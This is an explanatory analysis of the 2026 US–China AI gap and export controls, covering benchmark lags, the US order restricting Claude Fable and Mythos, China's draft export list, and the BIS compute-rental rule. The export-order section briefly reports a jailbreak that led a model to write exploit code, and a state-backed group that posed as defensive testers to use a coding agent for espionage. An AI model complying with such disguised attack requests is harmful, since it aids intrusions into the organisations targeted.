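V4 scored close to the frontier model on well-known tests with public questions, where both models score so high that there is little room for a difference. It did much worse on the two tests whose questions are not public, and on computer security, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the problems. Developers can train on problems like those in public tests, deliberately or not. But the private tests also involve unusual reasoning or long programming tasks, and V4 may have been weaker at those.

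CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not choose them for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running V4 correctly. Both steps made it less likely that a test run by the American government would be unfair to a Chinese model.

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

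probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^–(θ – δ))

If a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A model that solves problems few others solve gets a higher ability than one that solves only easy ones. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds. On a problem that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

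### How Kimi K3.1 Pro compared

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but received substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. K3.1 Pro also ranked above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

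On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model does programming work, Moonshot reported 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 67 percent for K3.1 Pro, the highest score it had recorded for any model at the time. K3.1 Pro came third on a ranking based on real work tasks, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese press report.

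By these results, K3.1 Pro was a frontier model for a few weeks in autumn 2026, at least in the kinds of work the index covers. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Any rule that defined second-tier models by their distance from the frontier would have reclassified K3.1 Pro within about a month, even though the model itself had not changed.

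K3.1 Pro was further behind on cyberattacks. On 8 December AISI reported that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier one (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Neither completed the hardest network, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

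Maier notes that Moonshot had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before publishing the weights. The gap on these tests would probably have been smaller otherwise, so it may reflect Moonshot's caution as well as its shortage of chips.

### How to calculate a lag in months

A lag is easier to picture than a difference in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates it like this:

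lag at release = date the open weights came out – date a public closed model first reached the same score

Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached around 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. The lag would be 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began offering the model through its own service.

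An open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model replaces it. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days, while Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days at release and K3 by 95. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lags longer.

Other analysts use other tests or methods and get different answers:

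| Who measured it | Tests | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) | 70 short computer-security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
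| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from the models, since V4 was older than K3 and K3.1 Pro and probably weaker at release than they were at theirs. Some also comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

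The gap also depends on the length of the task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older at every level of difficulty. On the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also do not show whether a model stopped because it lacked technical skill or because it lost track of a long task.

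Tests that have become too easy can make a lag look shorter than it is, so the research firm SemiAnalysis compares each period's models on tests suited to that period and sets the best result to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 scored by GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps were usually similar because the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, but Raschka's lags exclude closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and include American open-weight models. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so a shortage of chips cannot be the only reason for a lag.

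### What narrows the gap

Chinese developers have partly made up for their chip shortage by using chips more efficiently. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. K3 has 896 experts but sends each token to about 16 of them, so it uses under 4 percent of its parameters at a time, compared with more than 5 percent for DeepSeek's V3.

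A 2.5-fold gain is valuable but small compared with a compute gap of at least 20-fold. Developers must have found several such gains to achieve K3's results with GPT-4's training compute.

Moonshot also improved K3 without pretraining a new model. In the three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro, more reinforcement learning raised its score on the ranking of real work tasks by 312 points to 1,846, within 20 points of Opus 5.5, according to 字母榜. On a chess-style rating scale, a 312-point lead corresponds to winning about 86 percent of direct comparisons. Much of the gap at K3's release was therefore not due to the size of its pretraining run.

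Open publication spreads these methods quickly. Moonshot published a technical report describing how it trained K3, and within days of K3's release Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model nearly as large. According to the Tencent article, the two together are a sign that a repeatable recipe for such models now exists. American developers can use this recipe too, as they can DeepSeek's methods.

Distillation is the most disputed cause, because a company that did it in secret would be catching up partly by taking from the companies ahead of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refused to answer questions about attacks, since a model trained on their answers would learn programming but little about hacking. This is only an inference, because a model trained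 mostly on ordinary programming problems would show the same pattern without distillation.

K3 also led a coding ranking run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 was a reason to question the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking makes it less likely that distillation explains all of K3's performance, but doesn't rule distillation out, because a student model can sometimes beat its teacher. An American company has also learned from a Chinese model. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune.

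### What widens the gap

Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research computing. The rest includes experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. A company with few chips can still complete one good final run, but it can try fewer ideas beforehand, and each takes longer to test.

Reinforcement learning also needs more chips as tasks get longer, because each attempt uses more computing power. A model that works on a program for a day before anyone can judge the result produces very little feedback for the computing power it uses. This may be why Chinese models do worst on long tasks, although that is a guess.

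Serving users takes chips away from training, but it also produces data and revenue to buy more chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in some areas, partly by training on feedback from their users. A company that publishes its weights cannot easily collect that feedback, since many people run the model on other companies' machines. It also earns less from the model. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Meanwhile, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

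Shortly before Moonshot released K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder). Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind then cited K3 as a reason to doubt the assumption, behind both American investment and export controls, that computing power determines capability. K3 was good enough to cast doubt on SemiAnalysis's claim, but early assessments placed it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, even though Moonshot itself had published them.

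K3.1 Pro is the better counterexample because it briefly ranked second in the world on general tests, three months after K3, though it lost the place within weeks. So far the evidence fits a weaker claim than SemiAnalysis's: a developer with a small fraction of the compute can match the leaders on many tasks soon after they reach a new level, but it has not been able to take the lead or stay level with them.

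A model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for some purposes, and it costs less. AISI reported that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but a user could have run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

### Expectations for 2027

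Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of late-2026 closed frontier models during 2027. That follows almost directly from the lags of 2026. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so if open-weight models trail by AISI's estimate of four to seven months, they would match it between March and June 2027.

The lag on cyberattacks narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The lag in general ability widened, from three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate to four months since January 2026. When AISI published the 4–7 month range in July, it warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. K3.1 Pro's results in December suggest that they could, at least up to the level of Mythos 5.

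Forecasts of computing power, such as Epoch AI's for Huawei, suggest a wider gap. Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding computing power faster than the rest of the world in 2026, but thinks this cannot continue for long. Within a few years, the leading companies may be using so much of the world's supply that they can grow only as fast as chipmakers increase production. That could slow progress at the frontier and give trailing companies more time to catch up.

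## June to October 2026: controls on named models and on Chinese AI technology

In June 2026, fear of cyberattacks led the US to impose its first export control on access to particular language models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to both.

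### The order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the order. A year earlier, he had argued for selling China the fourth-best American chip. The order required Anthropic to get a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

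Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the government privately tells a single company that a certain export now requires a licence. These letters take effect without a published rule. The government often sends them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The letter cited two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being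 diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but he did not say what the models could do for such users or what evidence he had. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Nolan writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

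The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did every other company's models.

### Is using a model an export?

People who use Fable send it text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the model's weights, which stay in a data centre. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export if the foreigners do not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the agency lacked it.

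The government could reply that distillation lets users extract part of a model's ability without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Skilled engineers can often reconstruct a program's source code from its executable, yet the export rules do not treat giving the executable to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also finds it odd that Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict foreigners of every nationality.

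Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How access came back

Lutnick restored access to Mythos first. In a letter on 26 June, he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not lift the restriction on Fable.

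Mythos returned first, although it was the more dangerous version. The government could vet each organisation that received Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, and only Fable's safeguards prevented a malicious user from misusing the same underlying model.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on standards for these and future models. Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others.

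According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model that the order did not restrict, answers instead.

### Drawing the line by name

The letter identified the frontier by naming two models, without specifying an amount of training compute or a test score. A compute threshold could not have separated Fable from Mythos, because they came from the same training run, and it would not have accounted for the safeguards that the government's decision depended on.

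A control on named models also takes effect quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave companies four months to comply with its control on model weights. By contrast, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled the models that night.

Developers, however, cannot plan for this kind of control. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before the release, and Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying the government had given its approval. Other companies could not tell from the letter whether their next models would be restricted. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions" he was drawing among advanced models and whether publicly available models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

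A list of named models also goes out of date. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by September and released Fable 5.2 in November. The June letter named neither, so the government would have needed a new letter or a broad reading of the old one to restrict them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds once it knows which model features concern it. That would give developers notice, but BIS would have to find a metric that reflects the danger.

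The order also had little effect on China's ability to train models. If it had lasted, Chinese developers would have found it harder to distil Fable, but they could still have used their own chips, rented chips and the outputs of other American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable became available again.

### The case for the order, and the objections

The best argument for the order is that someone can do serious harm with a model without possessing its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had passed its requests off as defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Limits on chips or weights would not have stopped this, because the group was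 using a commercial service.

Mythos was also much better at hacking than the models available in 2025. Anthropic had reported that an earlier preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the jailbreak had given the public those abilities, foreign intelligence services could have used them within hours. Officials had to decide before they knew how serious the jailbreak was, and a pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend.

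The later evidence was weaker than the order implied. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, a second-tier Chinese model could already do what had prompted a worldwide control.

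The order also took a defensive tool away from network defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

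OpenAI faced similar pressure without a licence requirement. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

Some observers suspected politics played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security argued that the department could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat and saying whether other companies' models also posed it.

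At first, allied governments had received no exemption. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare their position to reliance on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The possibility that Washington might switch GPS off helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Because few countries can afford to train a frontier model, many would turn to Chinese open-weight models. An order meant to keep American AI from China could therefore win customers for Chinese developers. But in October, Beijing proposed restricting its companies' models too.

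### China's draft of 16 October

Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, their options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft closer to the lighter end. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 AI technologies that cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026).

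Unlike Lutnick's letter, the draft has numerical thresholds. It would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability is at a world-leading level, meaning among the top ten.

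Models trained on data that China classes as "important" would also be restricted, and exports of those trained on its more sensitive "core" data would be banned.

The first threshold is the same number that BIS had chosen in January 2025. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the first two thresholds are fairly close. The standard formula gives the amount of text at which a model with 2 trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations:

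10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens

That is a little over half of what DeepSeek used for V3. But the two thresholds are far apart for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3 is well above the second threshold, yet its pretraining probably took no more than a quarter of 10^26 operations, so a rule based on compute alone would not have covered it.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights | Position under the draft |
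|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Open | Above the size threshold, but exempt because it is public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Open version available | Above the size threshold, open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Open | In the top ten, but exempt because it is public |

The top-ten condition adjusts as the best models improve, so officials would not have to keep raising it. It could also cover strong second-tier models, since a model can be months behind the leader and still rank tenth. But developers can't know in advance where a model will rank, and they would need to know which ranking counts.

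The draft sets capability thresholds for agents. For example, it would restrict planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of those steps. Another threshold covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. Under separate entries, China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws, the ability that had worried Washington in Fable.

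### What companies could still export

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the commerce ministry's spokesperson described as nearly immediate in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. China would thus lift controls on second-tier technology as newer methods replace it, much as American officials once did with chips.

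Foreigners could keep using even restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026). For example, a German bank could use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet without a licence. Baidu would need a licence to give the bank a copy to run on its own servers. If Baidu instead ran the model on Baidu's own cloud servers in Germany, Baidu could get the licence automatically.

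Beijing also worried about losing ownership of its technology. Manus, an AI agent company that began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the deal in April 2026. 荣 describes the case as an important push towards the new controls.

The public could comment until 15 November, but one requirement applied at once. Companies had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or passing control of it to a foreign owner. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the interim system had not stopped open releases of models that large.

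### How the two governments' lines differ

Lutnick's June order applied to anyone abroad who used Fable, while the Chinese draft would control transfers of the technology itself and not restrict such use. The shelved US AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict use over a network either, so the Chinese draft resembles that rule more than the June order. Like the rule, the draft would not prevent distillation.

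The controls differ because the two governments had different aims. Lutnick wanted to stop foreign intelligence services from using a dangerous ability that they could access through an ordinary account. The Chinese ministries also cited misuse, but they were trying to keep valuable know-how under Chinese control while letting their companies keep foreign customers. A ban on network access would have badly hurt those companies, many of whose customers chose Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to get.

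The American rule of 2025 exempted open-weight models. China would require a licence for a new open-source release above the thresholds, even if it granted one automatically, so it could later start refusing licences if it decided that a model was too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

The two governments also disagree about which models are worth controlling, since a model that is second-tier by world standards can still be among the best a country has. American and British testers found K3 well behind the frontier at cyberattacks, but China's draft would have classed it as a restricted technology if Moonshot had kept the weights closed.

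Neither measure limits how large a model Chinese companies may train. The Chinese draft offers automatic licences for technology they need to build and run their own data centres abroad or have chips made there. Beijing proposed making it easier for its companies to use foreign computing power a month before BIS moved to restrict what they could rent.

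## November 2026: a limit on the computing power Chinese firms can rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could rent thousands of them in another country. On 19 November, a BIS interim final rule restricting such rentals took effect. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 758 H100s.

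### How renting escaped the controls

BIS itself had left the gap open. It advised companies in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. At the time, BIS had no limits on AI chips that firms could avoid by renting.

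After October 2022, renting computing power to Chinese companies became a large business. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, each billion dollars would have bought 25,000 chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed of also sending chips into China, which was already illegal.

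The total is uncertain, with estimates for all Chinese rentals ranging from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ByteDance alone is expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough for about 450,000 H100s.

Congress tried to close the gap first. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. He said that Chinese companies could "access our tech through the cloud" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

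Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence for advanced chips, wherever they were based. Companies became less sure of this requirement after BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy one H100 but could still rent 50,000 from another company there without one.

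*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia had also set a limit, holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applied to capacity, a partner with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

BIS released its much stricter rule a week later, days after Jensen Huang temporarily left Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, who had written about the rental gap for the Council on Foreign Relations, said the announcement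 showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was completing the rule itself, so the dispute may have been more about the rule's timing or contents than about whether to issue it.

### What the rule requires

BIS added a condition to exports of the chips themselves rather than declaring that renting a chip is an export. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or to their subsidiaries.

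According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, either at one data centre or across linked ones. Linked centres share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network so that they work as a unit.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold, BIS treats the change in use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the centre bought the chips for other customers.

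A data centre in Japan with 5,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to Alibaba without a licence, because they total 7.9 million TPP. If Alibaba wanted 300 more, the total would rise to about 12.7 million TPP and the data centre would have to apply for a licence first. The rule is less clear if the 300 chips go to Tencent instead, because its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Each Chinese customer might have its own allowance, or all of them might have to share one.

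The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own advanced chips in a third country. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent a large cluster that it could not buy.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, so a cloud provider would have to know what the chips were being used for. Switching more than 12 million TPP to training a language model would require a licence.

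A second licence requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It applies even if no Chinese company is involved. Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not extend to the rental limit, so Microsoft could receive chips for its own use in Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to Tencent.

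The commerce secretary can add more countries to the five. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to get chips.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which would mainly hurt companies that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 would help a company contest them.

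The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide chip licensing and its control on model weights. BIS had never enforced either, so the repeal changed little in practice, but US export law no longer has a general threshold for models, in training compute or any other measure. BIS kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that authority, BIS could hardly control data centres in Japan or Malaysia that use chips made in Taiwan.

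The new rule has no obvious effect on data centres inside the United States, because using chips there does not involve exporting them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis analysis, notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Lawler's bill could close this gap by giving BIS power over remote access.

### What 12 million TPP can train

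At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is equal to 750,000 trillion operations per second. Assume that a Chinese company rents this much from one data centre, uses all of it for a single training run at 40 percent utilisation, and runs it for 90 days without a break:

(7.5 × 10^17) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 70 percent of what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3. The company could finish a run of that size in a little over four months, or in nearly five at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

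The table shows how long larger runs would take. The last column gives the time if ten data centres, each just below the threshold, could work together without losing any speed.

| Training run | FLOP | One centre, 16 bits | One centre, 8 bits | Ten centres, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 2 months | 13 days |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | 1 year | 6 months | 5 weeks |
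| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 12 weeks |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 40 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 14 weeks |
| Former US threshold for model weights | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 13 months |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 49 years | 24 years | 5 years |

The 8-bit figures are optimistic because they are based on the same utilisation as the 16-bit figures. DeepSeek reached only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak with V3, so in practice it did no better than the 16-bit figures.

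The type of chip also affects how much computing power a company can rent under the limit. The full Blackwell chip has a TPP of nearly 60,000, largely because of its speed at 4 bits, so about 200 of them, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold. At 16 bits, those 200 chips perform about a third fewer operations per second than 758 H100s. A company training at 16 bits would therefore get more computing power from the same allowance by renting the older H100s.

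Renting from several unlinked data centres is the most obvious way round the threshold. Ten centres could provide the equivalent of 7,580 H100s, several times the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. However, pretraining requires chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the centres could make them count as linked. It is unclear whether this would apply if the centres had different owners and only the customer connected them. The question has some practical relevance because researchers have trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections by exchanging updates less often.

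Other uses of computing power are much easier to split across sites. In reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can generate attempts at different problems and send back only the results. Experiments and inference can also run independently. DeepSeek has served its users with groups of 32 H800s to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. Four such pairs would fit below the threshold in a single data centre, so a company could serve many users from scattered sites without a licence.

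SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their models abroad, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This arrangement would fit the rule's threshold, although BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models. It would also fit Beijing's policy of using its limited imports of Nvidia chips for training.

### Whether the threshold tolerates second-tier models

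Without a licence, a Chinese company can rent enough computing power to train another DeepSeek-V3, but far too little for a frontier run. The threshold could easily be read as permission to train second-tier models. BIS says the rule prevents access at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", which implies that it considers anything below 12 million TPP less worrying.

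BIS does not say, however, that it accepts second-tier training. The limit applies to the rate of computing, not the size of a model, so a company may use 758 H100s for a week or for five years. It may also pretrain a model on chips in China and use rented chips abroad only to improve it, as long as the rented computing power stays below the threshold. Moonshot raised K3.1 Pro to near the top of the rankings without a new pretraining run, but it has not said how much computing power that took.

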